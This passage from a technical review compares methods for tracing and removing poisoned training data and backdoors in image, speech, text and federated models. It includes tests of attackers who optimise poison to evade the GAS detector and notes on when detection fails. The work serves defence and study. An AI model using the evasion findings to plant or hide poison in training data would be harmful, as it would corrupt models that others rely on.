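For the image backdoors, both GAS and GAS-L improved steadily as the attacks used more poisoned examples. A random ranking would also score higher with more poisoned examples, but only by about four percentage points over this range, so chance explains little of the gain. Scores for image poisoning showed no clear trend, and the lowest came from the smallest attack.

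The loop also removed poison at every attack size tested. For two digit pairs in speech, GAS removed at least 99% of the poison and at most 0.17% of the clean data, with either 10 or 30 poisoned recordings. With 50 to 400 poisoned images, it removed between 29% and 68% of the poison and at most 0.18% of the clean data. Test accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the original for both speech and images.

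### Alternatives to retraining

Retraining after every round may take too much computation for a large model. The simplest alternative that Hammoudeh and Lowd mention is to correct the known prediction with a rule. The organisation could add the competitor to a list of senders whose mail always gets through. This works immediately and removes no clean data, but it leaves the poison in place. It also works poorly against a backdoor, because the attacker can put the trigger into new messages that the rule does not cover.

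Another option is machine unlearning, which adjusts an existing model to remove the effect of chosen training examples. Some unlearning methods are certified, which means they guarantee a result close to retraining without those examples, but most are approximate. *Delta-Influence* (2024), which can trace poison from a single affected test input, tests retraining and five unlearning algorithms for removing it.

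Researchers developed most unlearning methods for privacy requests, in which people ask a company to delete their data and the company knows exactly which examples to remove. These methods aim to match a model retrained without those examples. This aim can be wrong for poison, as *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also notes, because retraining on data that still contains poison reproduces the attack.

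Goel and colleagues compared retraining with four approximate methods on their CIFAR-10 backdoor. Only one, selective synaptic dampening, worked when they had identified just 10% of the poison. It finds parameters that matter much more to the identified poison than to the rest of the data, and shrinks them. This can disable a backdoor because relatively few parameters link the trigger to the wrong label. But accuracy on images without the trigger, originally 90.5%, fell by an average of 8.9 points, a drop that *Potion* (2024) calls severe. The method failed completely when the researchers instead swapped labels between two classes, which spread the effect over many more parameters.

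Unlearning can be easier when there are only two classes. On medical scans labelled as showing cancer or not, a method called Scrub worked well even when the researchers had identified only some of the poisoned examples. Scrub pushes the model away from its original answers on the identified examples, and with two classes this pushes it towards the correct answers. Scrub might also work on a spam filter, which has two classes too.

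These results may not carry over directly to poison found with GAS. Goel and colleagues assumed that the identified examples were a random sample of the poison and contained no clean data. The removal loop instead finds the examples with the most influence on one target and includes a few clean ones by mistake.

Knowing the target would also help a defender choose an unlearning method's settings. Goel and colleagues could not assume that a developer would know the correct labels for the affected inputs, so they chose settings using the average of accuracy on validation data and the share of identified poisoned examples whose classification had changed. A defender with a confirmed target can also check directly whether the model classifies it correctly after unlearning.

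## Other ways to trace a wrong prediction to poisoned data

FIT searches an analysis set for targets, then removes the poison behind a confirmed target. Several later methods also trace poison, but they start from a wrong prediction that someone has already noticed, so they could replace FIT's removal step but not its search.

Delta-Influence, Poison Forensics and PIFC-CLD assume that poisoned data caused the wrong prediction. FLForensics and UTrace can also help a defender decide whether it did.

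### Delta-Influence

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, start from one test image that the model misclassifies because of poison. They compare each training example's influence on that image with its influence on altered copies that carry a different label:

1. Estimate the influence of every training example on the image and its wrong label, using influence functions with EK-FAC.
2. Alter the image with a randomly chosen operation, such as blurring, rotating or changing the colours, and give it a random label.
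3. Estimate the influence of every training example on the altered copy, and subtract the original influence.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with other alterations and labels.
5. Flag the training examples whose influence falls by more than a threshold in all or nearly all of the comparisons.
6. Delete the flagged examples and retrain, or use an unlearning method.

Apart from a constant, the change in step 3 is:

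change(i) = ⟨g(altered) − g(test), H⁻¹ g(i)⟩

The formula as Li and colleagues print it has an extra minus sign, which would turn the fall they describe into a rise.

Suppose a backdoor makes a model classify a frog with a small patch as a truck. The poisoned training pictures, which have the same patch and the label "truck", strongly support that answer. If the defender changes the answer to "cat", the poisoned pictures count against it, so their influence drops sharply. Some clean pictures also lose influence, but different alterations affect different clean pictures, so few of them lose influence every time.

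Li and colleagues report that a threshold of 0 is generally a good starting point. At that threshold only the sign of each change matters, so a poisoned example with a short gradient counts as much as one with a long gradient, despite the low-loss penalty.

They tested the method on ResNet18 networks with three attacks. Besides BadNets, they used a frequency trigger, which adds a faint pattern over the whole image and also changes the labels. The third attack, Witches' Brew, keeps the labels and makes tiny changes to training images so that their gradients line up with the target's. The table gives the precision and recall for finding poisoned images in CIFAR-10 and in CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes:

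| Dataset and attack | Poison's share | TRAK | EK-FAC | Delta-Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, frequency trigger | 1% | 1.4% / 70.6% | 2.9% / 100% | 13.3% / 100% |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 1% | 1.0% / 49.8% | 0.8% / 17.4% | 3.3% / 19.4% |
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 1% | 1.9% / 93.6% | 2.8% / 67.1% | 17.6% / 99.1% |
| CIFAR-100, frequency trigger | 0.25% | 0.5% / 96.8% | 0.9% / 96.8% | 2.9% / 100% |
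| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 0.25% | 0.2% / 48.0% | 0.4% / 47.2% | 2.1% / 62.4% |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | 0.7% | 1.4% / 100% | 3.2% / 70.0% | 37.3% / 96.9% |

After the researchers deleted the images that Delta-Influence flagged and retrained the model, the attack success rate was below 5% in all six cases. EK-FAC achieved this in three cases, and no other existing method they tried did better.

TRAK's figures imply that it flagged about half the training set each time, so its recall of about 50% on Witches' Brew is no better than chance. Its AUROC, which does not depend on a cut-off, was only 0.49 to 0.79, though a stricter cut-off might have raised its precision. EK-FAC's AUROC ranged from 0.57 on Witches' Brew to 0.94 on a frequency trigger. When only one image in 400 is poisoned, even an AUROC of 0.94 can leave thousands of clean images ranked above much of the poison.

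Delta-Influence also flags many clean images. Based on its precision and recall, it deleted roughly 600 to 4,200 of them, or about 1% to 8% of the training set. Test accuracy barely fell, but Hammoudeh and Lowd's loop deleted far less clean data in its own tests, which used different attacks.

Against the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10, Delta-Influence found only 19.4% of the poisoned images, but deleting everything it flagged stopped the attack. When the researchers deleted the other 80.6% of the poisoned images instead, the attack still succeeded every time. They conclude that a few poisoned images caused almost all of the attack's effect. This is plausible, but the comparison is uneven because the first deletion also removed about 2,800 clean images, some of which may have contributed to the wrong prediction.

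The method needs to alter both the image and the label. When it changed only the label, it found nearly as much poison or more, but flagged more clean images. Changing only the image reduced recall on the CIFAR-10 frequency trigger from 100% to 26.4%, perhaps because a blurred or rotated image keeps much of its trigger.

Li and colleagues also tested Imagenette, a dataset of larger photographs in ten classes. EK-FAC again disabled all three attacks, but it reduced accuracy more than Delta-Influence did. For BadNets, test accuracy after retraining was 68.7% with EK-FAC and 79.7% with Delta-Influence. Delta-Influence's precision rose from 49.0% with one known target to 66.7% with five, and barely rose further with ten.

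A poisoned training image is a less reliable starting point for tracing poisoned data than a misclassified test image. For the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10, starting from a known poisoned image left the attack success rate at 100%. This is another reason to look for the target first.

Retraining and an unlearning method called CF worked best for removal. CF avoids full retraining and worked well despite the clean images that had been wrongly flagged. Selective synaptic dampening and Scrub also disabled the attacks but reduced accuracy.

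The researchers tuned the thresholds for the best balance of detection and false alarms on a validation set, which requires knowing which examples are poisoned. A defender normally doesn't know this. The results support the finding that ordinary influence estimates often miss poison. However, the results don't establish whether Delta-Influence is better than GAS, because the researchers did not test GAS or any other renormalised estimator.

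### Poison Forensics

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, work in the opposite direction. They discard groups of training examples that did not contribute to the error until only the poison is left. This suits attacks in which no single example has much effect, because the method tests whole groups:

1. For each training example, compute the gradient of the loss in the model's last layer, using a special label that gives every class the same probability.
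2. Divide the examples into two clusters with similar gradients.
3. For each cluster, fine-tune a copy of the model to give equal probabilities on that cluster's examples and the normal labels on all the others. This approximates a model that never learned from the cluster.
4. Check the loss on the misclassified input, using the wrong label. If it has not risen, the cluster was not needed for the error, so discard it.
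5. Divide the remaining examples again, and stop when no further cluster can go.

In one BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, the original model's average loss on the wrong label was 0.09. The loss fell to 0.02 after the model was fine-tuned to unlearn a clean cluster and rose to 6.91 after it was fine-tuned to unlearn a poisoned one, so the two cases were easy to tell apart.

The special label also avoids the low-loss penalty, although Shan and colleagues do not present it that way. With this label, the loss derivative depends on how far the model's probabilities are from being equal. With ten classes, its length is about 0.95 for an example that the model classifies with complete confidence, and close to 0 for an example to which it gives nearly equal probabilities. Poisoned examples that the model fits well therefore tend to have long gradients instead of short ones.

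The researchers traced 1,000 wrong predictions for each of nine combinations of attack and dataset:

| Attack | Dataset | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| BadNets | ImageNet | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Trojan (optimised trigger) | VGGFace | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Eyeglasses as trigger | Wenger faces | 99.5% | 97.1% |
| Bullseye Polytope | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 96.8% |
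| Bullseye Polytope | ImageNet | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Witches' Brew | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| Witches' Brew | ImageNet | 99.1% | 97.9% |
| Malware backdoor | Ember | 99.2% | 98.2% |

Of the nine attacks, only the first four change the labels. Bullseye Polytope surrounds the target with poisoned images in feature space. Tracing it took an average of 10.7 rounds on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.2 for BadNets, because its poison lies closer to the clean data.

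The poisoned examples that the method missed seem to have contributed little to the attack's success. Repeating the eyeglasses attack without them lowered its success rate by 0.08%, while leaving out a random set of poisoned examples of the same size lowered it by 1.02%.

The researchers also adapted earlier defences to the same task. Deep k-NN had a precision of 36% to 58% on the four attacks with Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew. Influence functions had precision and recall below 69% on BadNets with CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the influence function calculation had not finished after 15 days on four GPUs.

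These are the best published figures of any method here, and far above Delta-Influence's on the same Witches' Brew attack. But the two teams used different networks and settings, and Li and colleagues did not test Poison Forensics. The attacks that changed labels also poisoned 10% of the training set by default, which makes a cluster easier to find than when 1% or less is poisoned, as in many of Hammoudeh and Lowd's tests.

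Shan and colleagues assume that a poisoning attack caused the error. They write that their tool can help determine whether it did, but they treat reliably recognizing ordinary errors as beyond the paper's scope.

### FLForensics

In federated learning, many participants, called clients, train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends out the current model, each client trains it on its own data, and the server combines the changes they send back. Since the server never sees the training examples, it can trace a wrong prediction only to a client.

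Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, present FLForensics for this setting. The server saves the shared model and the clients' updates in some rounds, for example every tenth. When someone reports a misclassified input, it computes a score for each client:

s(i) = −sum, over the saved rounds t that client i took part in, of αₜ · ⟨gₜ(test), uₜ(i)⟩

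Here uₜ(i) is the client's update, αₜ is the learning rate and gₜ(test) is the gradient of the loss on the input with its wrong label. The score has a minus sign because an update that lowers the loss points against the gradient. The score resembles TracIn with clients in place of training examples. In the experiments, the researchers scaled each update to length one, much as GAS scales gradients.

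This score alone can't separate malicious clients from some innocent ones. Suppose 100 companies train a shared spam filter. A company that receives an unusual amount of spam pushes the filter towards "spam" for almost any message, including the newsletter, so the company gets a high score even though it isn't malicious.

The researchers therefore compute a second score, s′, in the same way and with the same label, but with a randomly generated input in place of the misclassified one. The company with a lot of spam should also have a high s′, but the attacker should not, because the poison supports "spam" mainly for the newsletter.

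The server groups clients with similar pairs of scores and keeps the clusters whose average s is positive. It then divides the sum of s′ by the sum of s for each cluster, and accuses the clusters whose ratio is no higher than the ratio for all the kept clusters together. Suppose there are two such clusters of equal size:

| Cluster | Average s | Average s′ | s′/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious clients | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
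| Innocent clients with much spam | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Both together | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

The first cluster's ratio is below 0.41, so the server accuses only the malicious clients.

Jia and colleagues tested FLForensics against three attacks on four image datasets and one dataset of tweets, with 20% of the clients malicious. It classified 95% to 100% of clients correctly and made no mistakes in 11 of the 15 tests. When it used only the first score, it wrongly flagged at least 10% of the innocent clients as malicious in 13 of the 15 tests.

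### Testing whether an error is a target

Under the rule for accusing clients, the server will accuse someone whenever any cluster has a positive average score, even if the reported error is an ordinary mistake. This is because the ratio for all the kept clusters is a weighted average of their separate ratios, so at least one cluster is always at or below it.

In the paper's eighth section, Jia and colleagues adapt the scores to decide whether a misclassified input is a target. If poison caused the error, some clients should support the wrong label for this input much more than for a random one. If it is an ordinary mistake, the two scores should be similar. The server computes s′/s for each cluster with a positive average s and calls the input an ordinary error if every ratio satisfies:

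α ≤ s′/s ≤ 1/α

With the paper's value of α = 0.2, an error counts as ordinary only if all the ratios lie between 0.2 and 5. In the example above, the malicious cluster's ratio is 0.05, so the newsletter counts as a target. If the two ratios were 0.7 and 0.9, the server would classify the error as ordinary and flag no one.

The test recognised 48 of 50 misclassified targets (96%) and wrongly flagged one of 50 other misclassified inputs as a target (2%).

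The result is promising, but the test was small. With one false alarm in 50, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 10%. The researchers report only one value of α and no false alarm rate for unpoisoned models. Half the inputs were targets, while in practice targets may be rare even among errors. If 10 of 1,000 reported errors were targets, a test with the same accuracy would flag about 10 targets and 20 ordinary errors.

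The test doesn't require the correct label, so a defender could in principle run it on predictions that nobody has reported, which would make it a search method like FIT. However, the researchers used it only on known errors. The test might also help confirm FIT's suspected targets, because it compares each input with a random one that has the same label, not with other predictions.

### Using FLForensics on individual training examples

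A defender who holds all the training data can use the same two scores by treating each training example as a client and its gradient as the update. Jia and colleagues compared this version with Poison Forensics and GAS on 20,431 CIFAR-10 pictures with very unequal class sizes. They put a trigger on 10% of the pictures and used a large class as the attacker's label:

| Method | Clean examples wrongly flagged | Poisoned examples missed |
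|---|---|---|
| Poison Forensics | 18.9% | 0.0% |
| GAS with clustering | 19.1% | 0.0% |
| FLForensics | 0.8% | 0.5% |

At these rates, only about 37% of the examples that Poison Forensics flagged were poisoned, compared with at least 98% in its own paper's tests. Its precision may therefore depend on balanced classes.

The result is weaker evidence against GAS because the comparison left out two steps that Hammoudeh and Lowd use with it. GAS only produces scores, so Jia and colleagues added their own clustering to decide which examples to flag. Hammoudeh and Lowd instead compare examples within the predicted class, which addresses the same problem of large classes, and adjust the cut-off by retraining.

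### UTrace

*UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) applies GAS to a different kind of shared training, in which several data owners contribute encrypted data. It scores each owner by the average of the highest GAS values among that owner's examples, typically the top 32, because an average over all the examples would hide a small amount of poison among clean data. The system can save compressed gradients during training so that the owners don't have to supply their data again.

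To avoid accusing anyone over an ordinary error, the researchers train clean models, collect the models' mistakes and set a cut-off that those mistakes rarely exceed. This requires trusted data. When one to four of ten data owners were malicious, UTrace identified 95% to 99.8% of the malicious owners in BadNets attacks on CIFAR-10. It did much worse on attacks that keep correct labels. In Witches' Brew attacks, it identified a lone malicious owner half the time, and when there were four, it identified none of them.

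Rose and colleagues also found a weakness in tracing by unlearning, the approach that Poison Forensics uses. When they added random labels to the poisoned examples of a BadNets attack, an unlearning method's average precision in ranking the owners fell from 1 to between 0.48 and 0.65, while UTrace's stayed above 0.99.

### PIFC-CLD

*PIFC-CLD* (Abomakhleb, Abd Jalil and colleagues, 2026) traces poisoned images by distance alone. It takes the training images with the wrongly predicted label and selects the k nearest to the target in the network's feature space. It then divides these into two clusters and flags as poisoned the cluster whose centre is nearer to the target. The method is fast because it needs no gradients. It is best suited to attacks like Bullseye Polytope, which place the poison near the target.

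They report 99% precision and 95% recall on CIFAR-10 with k = 25, but there are several reasons to doubt these figures:

- The paper contradicts itself about the method. One equation selects the nearer cluster, while the algorithm listing selects the farther one and clusters the whole class instead of the nearest k images.
- The researchers write that they poisoned 10% or 20% of the training data. If that means thousands of images, a method that examines only 25 can't find 95% of them.
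- They report that accuracy on clean images was 36.7% before the defence and 98.2% after it. A targeted attack should barely change accuracy, so the first figure suggests a fault in the experiment.
- They describe the network as a Wide-ResNet-28-10, but the number of parameters they give, 11,181,642, is that of a standard ResNet-18 with ten classes.

Abomakhleb and colleagues tested only one attack on one dataset and did not compare their method with any other. Poison Forensics had already achieved 98.4% precision and 96.8% recall against the same attack on CIFAR-10. Distance in feature space may still be a useful first check, but the Abomakhleb paper is weak evidence for it.

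### What each method needs

A defender could use FIT to find a target, confirm that the prediction is wrong, and then trace it with Delta-Influence or Poison Forensics. None of the papers tests this combination. Delta-Influence and Poison Forensics don't need checkpoints from training, which helps if the organisation kept only the final model, but FIT's search with GAS does. In the table, "retraining" refers only to what a method needs to find the poison. Removing the poison's effect from the model takes further retraining or unlearning, except with FIT, whose loop finds the poison and removes its effect together.

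| Method | Known error | Training data | Checkpoints | Retraining | Returns | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIT with GAS | Not needed | Needed | Several | After each round of removal | Ranked predictions, then poisoned examples | Speech, images, text |
| Delta-Influence | Needed | Needed | Final model only | None | Poisoned examples | Images |
| Poison Forensics | Needed | Needed | Final model only | Fine-tuning for each cluster | Poisoned examples | Images, malware |
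| FLForensics | Needed | Not needed | Several, with clients' updates | None | Malicious clients, and whether the error is a target | Images, tweets |
| UTrace | Needed | Not needed if gradients are saved | Several | Clean models, to set the cut-off | Ranked data owners | Images, text, malware |
| PIFC-CLD | Needed | Needed | Final model only | None | Poisoned images | CIFAR-10, one attack |

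## When the method fails and how attackers can respond

FIT can fail by missing a target or by flagging a prediction that nobody attacked. It misses a target when the poisoned examples don't form a visible group at the top of the influence profile. Hammoudeh and Lowd expect this if the attack uses fewer than κ poisoned examples, if it uses so many that they no longer look unusual, or if the poison appears to influence the target no more than the clean data does.

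### Attacks that leave no visible group

When an attack uses fewer than κ poisoned examples, the tail score skips them all. Suppose six of 50,000 training emails are poisoned, and each has an influence 12 units of spread above the median. With κ = 10, the tail score is the tenth-largest value, which belongs to the fourth most influential clean email. If the clean values follow a normal distribution, the score is about 3.8, compared with about 3.5 for an ordinary email. Small differences in the shape of the profiles could hide that gap. A plot of the profile would still show six isolated points far to the right, and a κ of 5 would give a score of 12.

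This is mainly a risk with easy targets. Hammoudeh and Lowd avoided it in their tests by lowering κ to match the number of poisoned recordings when a speech backdoor left fewer than ten in the training set. A defender who doesn't know the size of the attack can't do this. Even with this adjustment, the average AUPRC for finding targets with GAS was about 0.80 for the smallest attacks, compared with 0.96 for the largest.

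The method can also fail when an attack is too large, and Hammoudeh and Lowd give 10% of the training set as an example. The problem is worst when the defender standardises within the predicted class. Suppose a training set of 50,000 pictures in ten classes includes 5,000 poisoned ones, all with the attacker's label. If the clean pictures are evenly spread across the classes, only 4,500 of them have that label, so most of that class is poisoned. The median then falls among the poisoned pictures, and the tail score measures only how much they differ from one another. The profile would have two large humps instead of a main hump with a small one to its right. Standardising against the whole training set would avoid this, but it would bring back the ordinary differences between classes.

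Hammoudeh and Lowd argue that someone who controls a tenth of the data is hard to stop without further assumptions. In their test with 1,000 poisoned pictures out of 10,000, GAS still ranked the poison well for a known target, but they didn't test whether tail scores would have found the target. The test also had only two classes, so the poison made up less than a fifth of the pictures with the attacker's label. A defender might notice such a large attack in other ways, for example by checking 100 random training examples. About ten would be poisoned, although those from a clean-label attack could look harmless.

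The most serious problem is poison whose influence values lie within the range of the clean data, because the target's profile then looks like any other and no choice of κ helps. This can happen when the poison is weak, if a few mild influences are enough to change a borderline prediction, or when it is strong but the estimator understates its influence. Hammoudeh and Lowd acknowledge this possible weakness and say that an attacker's chance of exploiting it depends on the dataset, model, target and attack.

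### Tests against attackers who know the defence

Hammoudeh and Lowd ran two tests with poison designed to escape GAS. In one, the attacker chose which pictures to poison so that they would appear uninfluential. The attack was a backdoor that made a network classify cars as dogs, and the attacker knew the network's random starting parameters, which the usual assumptions rule out. In the other, the attacker optimised the poisoned pictures themselves to have low GAS values while still changing the target's label. This test used image poisoning, the attack that GAS handled worst. The table gives average AUPRC values:

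| Test | Task | Estimator | Ordinary attack | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen pictures | Finding the poison | GAS | 0.997 | 0.925–0.940 |
| Chosen pictures | Finding the poison | GAS-L | 0.999 | 0.942–0.947 |
| Optimised pictures | Finding the poison | GAS | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Optimised pictures | Finding the poison | GAS-L | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Optimised pictures | Finding the target | GAS | 0.86 | 0.78 |
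| Optimised pictures | Finding the target | GAS-L | 0.51 | 0.37 |

Choosing the pictures carefully made little difference, even for an attacker with extra knowledge. However, this test did not cover target identification, and Hammoudeh and Lowd do not report how often the attack succeeded.

The effect of optimisation is harder to judge. With GAS, the scores fell slightly and varied greatly between trials. If there were ten trials for each of the four pairs of classes, the standard error of the fall would be about 0.04 for finding the poison and 0.06 for finding the target, so chance could explain both falls. With GAS-L, the score for finding the target was already poor and fell by more than a quarter.

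Hammoudeh and Lowd convert the GAS scores for finding the target into average ranks of 1.16 and 1.28. These figures are one divided by the average AUPRC, which is the lowest the true average rank could be.

The removal loop deleted only 0.05% of the clean data on average when it used GAS against the optimised attack. It deleted 40% of the poison, compared with 65.1% in the standard image poisoning attack. The optimised attack was weaker to begin with, so removing less of the poison was probably enough to correct the target.

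Graphics memory severely limited this attacker. Optimising against GAS needed at least 12 times as much of it, and the researchers had cards with only 11.5 GB. The researchers therefore reduced the attack from 50 poisoned pictures to 40 and let the attacker estimate GAS from only four checkpoints of surrogate models, which stood in for the real one, while the defender's version used 150 checkpoints. These limits cut the attack success rate from 77.9% to 64.3% before the attacker tried to evade detection, and evasion lowered it only to 63.1%. The 19% fall that the paper reports therefore mostly reflects the hardware. Many current data-centre cards have several times as much memory, so the test is weak evidence about a better-equipped attacker.

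The main argument for the defence is that poison has to stay influential to work. Many attacks make the poison resemble the target inside the network, and this resemblance also affects the gradients that GAS compares. GAS adds up evidence from all of training, so poison that looks harmless at the end may still stand out earlier. Consistent with this argument, the attack's success rate fell to 50.0% when Hammoudeh and Lowd doubled the weight the attacker gave to evasion, and to 4.8% at ten times the weight.

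But the argument is about the poison's real influence. GAS only estimates that influence, and an attacker may be able to exploit any error in the estimate. Hammoudeh himself writes in his dissertation that adaptive attackers easily evade most existing empirical defences (those without a proof). FIT is also empirical, and two tests by its own developers are not enough to show that it is an exception.

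### Influence estimates that change between training runs

Influence estimates are often inaccurate in large networks, so they can miss poison even when the attacker hasn't tried to hide it. According to *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), influence functions were fairly accurate in small networks but often wrong in deep, wide ones such as ResNet-50. Their accuracy also depended on the penalty on large weights and on the choice of test input. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) considered the cause of the errors still unclear. They examined both the estimates and the procedures researchers use to check them.

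Influence estimates can also change from one training run to the next. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on MNIST digits in two ways that differed only in the order of the first two examples of one class. One of those examples had high influence when it came early in training and much lower influence when it came later. Influence functions, TRAK and TracIn each selected inconsistent sets of influential examples across many random seeds.

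Panda and colleagues did not test GAS, which depends less on batch order than TracIn. FIT can also tolerate some instability, because the tenth-largest influence value hardly changes if fifty poisoned emails swap places with one another between runs.

The method may fail in a run where the whole group has less influence than usual. GAS gave almost identical results across 30 networks in the test with handwritten zeros, but its results varied much more against image poisoning. The AUPRC for finding the target had standard deviations of 0.23 to 0.31 in the image tests, partly because they used different targets.

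A recent result gives some support to looking for groups. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) studies models for tabular data that learn from artificially generated tasks. It measures how stable influence rankings are across random seeds and checkpoints, first for single tasks and then for tasks grouped by the process that generated them:

| Estimator | Single tasks | Grouped tasks |
|---|---|---|
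| Influence functions | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.84 |

The gains are modest, and these experiments did not test data poisoning. Stable results can also be wrong, since two estimators can each give repeatable rankings and still disagree about which tasks matter.

Panda and colleagues include the randomness of training in their definition of influence. They consider a group of examples more influential when it is easier to tell, from the results of repeated training runs, whether the group was in the training set. Their method estimates this from a single run by comparing training steps whose batches include the group with steps whose batches do not.

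This definition can distinguish between groups that have the same average effect. Suppose removing one group raises accuracy by 0.1 points in every run, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten. A defender who retrains only once will probably miss the second effect.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, also try to predict how the training data affects the range of models that training could produce. They find that influence functions follow from this approach without the usual assumption that the loss is convex. An estimate that predicts a single retrained model badly may therefore still be informative about the range of possible models. This could help defenders find poison, since attackers also have to design it for many possible training runs.

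### Innocent predictions that look like targets

A prediction can have a high tail score without any attack if the model learned a rare case from a group of near-duplicates. Suppose the filter's training set contains 20 customs notices from one shipping agent, all correctly labelled "legitimate". The prediction for the next notice may depend almost entirely on those 20 emails, so its tail score could be as high as a target's.

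The customs notice is easy to clear because the filter classified it correctly, but a misclassified message is harder. Suppose a bank's genuine newsletter resembles 50 phishing emails correctly labeled as spam in the training set. The filter blocks the newsletter, and the phishing emails form a strong cluster in the newsletter's profile. Deleting them might let the newsletter through, but it could also let real phishing emails through. Jia and colleagues' test for ordinary errors, which compares the input with a random one, might not help, because the phishing emails would support the label "spam" much more strongly for the newsletter than for a random message, just as poison would.

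Hammoudeh uses the term "honest poison" for harmful training data that people add unintentionally. His example is insecure code in public repositories, which can make a model trained on it less safe. An employee might also mislabel fifty copies of a newsletter in a spam filter's training data. The influence profile could look just like an attack's. The organisation would need to correct the data either way, but it would be wrong to look for a culprit.

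Besides the true label and the source of the examples in the cluster, an analyst can check the following before deleting anything:

- **The labels in the cluster.** Are they correct, and who assigned them?
- **The effect of a trial removal.** Does a model retrained without the cluster make new mistakes on similar inputs? If more phishing emails get through, the cluster was useful.
- **A second training run.** Does the same cluster appear with a different random seed?

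### Damage from unnecessary removal

The removal loop stops only when the prediction changes, so it can do serious damage if it starts from a correct prediction. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested this with the backdoor that made a network classify cars as dogs. In their scenario, an attacker who wants to damage the whole model puts the trigger on a picture of a real dog, and FIT may mistake that picture for a target.

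Deleting the poison does not change this prediction, because thousands of clean dog pictures support the same answer. The loop therefore goes on to delete clean pictures until the network gets the dog wrong:

| Trigger | Clean data removed, GAS | Clean data removed, GAS-L | Change in accuracy, GAS | Change in accuracy, GAS-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 45.8% | 44.9% | −14.8 | −15.4 |
| Four pixels | 51.3% | 37.0% | −20.9 | −9.5 |
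| Noise pattern | 34.4% | 28.3% | −11.8 | −6.2 |

Accuracy changes are in percentage points. At worst, the loop deleted about half of the clean training set, roughly as many pictures as there were pictures of dogs.

These figures come from the faster version of the loop, because the standard version would have taken too long. Hammoudeh and Lowd think the figures may understate the damage. However, a search that keeps doubling the amount of deleted data can also delete more than necessary, so the standard loop might have deleted less.

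An attacker can also try repeatedly. Even if FIT mistakes only 5% of such dogs for targets, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

The same thing could happen by accident if FIT flagged an innocent, correct prediction. The damage would depend on what else supported the answer. Deleting the 20 customs notices alone might make the filter block the next one, which would stop the loop. But if thousands of ordinary emails also supported the answer, the loop could delete many of them too.

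The simplest safeguard is to have a person check the true label before the loop starts. This takes seconds for a picture of a dog, but it may require an expert for a medical scan or a suspicious program.

The other safeguard is a cap on how much the loop can remove before a person reviews the case. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest basing the cap on experiments or on the largest share of the training data an attacker could plausibly control. The cap can also limit the drop in the model's performance on held-out data. In their main experiments, the loop deleted at most about 3% of the training set on average, including the poison. A cap of 5% would therefore have let most of those repairs finish while preventing the losses in the table. It would also interrupt the repair of a very large attack, and the reviewer would then have to decide whether to continue.

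When the loop reaches the cap, the defender can also delete only the training examples with clearly anomalous influence, even if the prediction has not changed. This can be worthwhile because tracing a correct prediction can still reveal poisoned examples. For dogs with the trigger, GAS found the poisoned pictures with an average AUPRC of 0.987 for the noise pattern and 0.937 for four pixels, but only 0.660 for one pixel.

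## Computing cost and use on large language models

Almost all of FIT's running time goes into computing gradients at each checkpoint and comparing every training example with every prediction in the analysis set. A gradient has one entry per model parameter, so a larger model makes this slower. Hammoudeh and Lowd give the total running time as proportional to:

parameters × training examples × checkpoints × predictions checked

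Doubling any of the four factors doubles the time. For comparison, training computes one gradient per example in each pass through the data. In the text poisoning experiment, the researchers trained the model for four passes and saved 12 checkpoints, so computing a single influence profile takes three times as many training gradients as training the model. The removal loop usually takes less computation than the search because each round recomputes only one target's profile, although the loop also retrains the model.

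A training example's gradient is the same whichever prediction the defender is checking, so the defender can compute it once and compare it with several test gradients held in the graphics card's memory. Saving all the training gradients to disk would avoid even more computation, but for the text model it would take about 400 terabytes.

Hammoudeh and Lowd timed GAS on one Nvidia K80, a graphics card from 2014. The last column multiplies the shared time by the number of predictions in each analysis set:

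| Attack | Seconds per prediction, alone | Predictions sharing gradients | Seconds per prediction, shared | Predictions in the set | Hours for the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 2,605 | 20 | 489 | 230 | 31 |
| Image backdoors | 9,252 | 16 | 1,473 | 285 | 117 |
| Image poisoning | 24,267 | 135 | 2,088 | 451 | 262 |
| Text poisoning | 27,723 | 5 | 8,971 | 126 | 314 |

Sharing helped least with text because the model is so large that only five test gradients were held in memory at once. A card with more memory would help only up to a point, because each prediction still needs its own dot products. If the rest of the work divides evenly among the predictions that share it, the two text figures imply that the dot products alone take about 4,300 seconds per review on this card.

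### Screening with one checkpoint

For large models, Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest checking the predictions in two phases. The defender first ranks the whole analysis set using very few checkpoints, perhaps only the last one. They then compute full influence profiles for the highest-ranked predictions, such as the top tenth. If the time is proportional to the number of checkpoints, the 126 film reviews would take:

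- 314 hours to check in full (126 × 8,971 seconds);
- 26 hours to screen with one of the 12 checkpoints;
- 31 hours to recheck the top tenth with all 12.

Screening and rechecking together take about 58 hours, less than a fifth of the time needed for a full run. The work is easy to split between machines, so 16 such cards could finish in under four hours.

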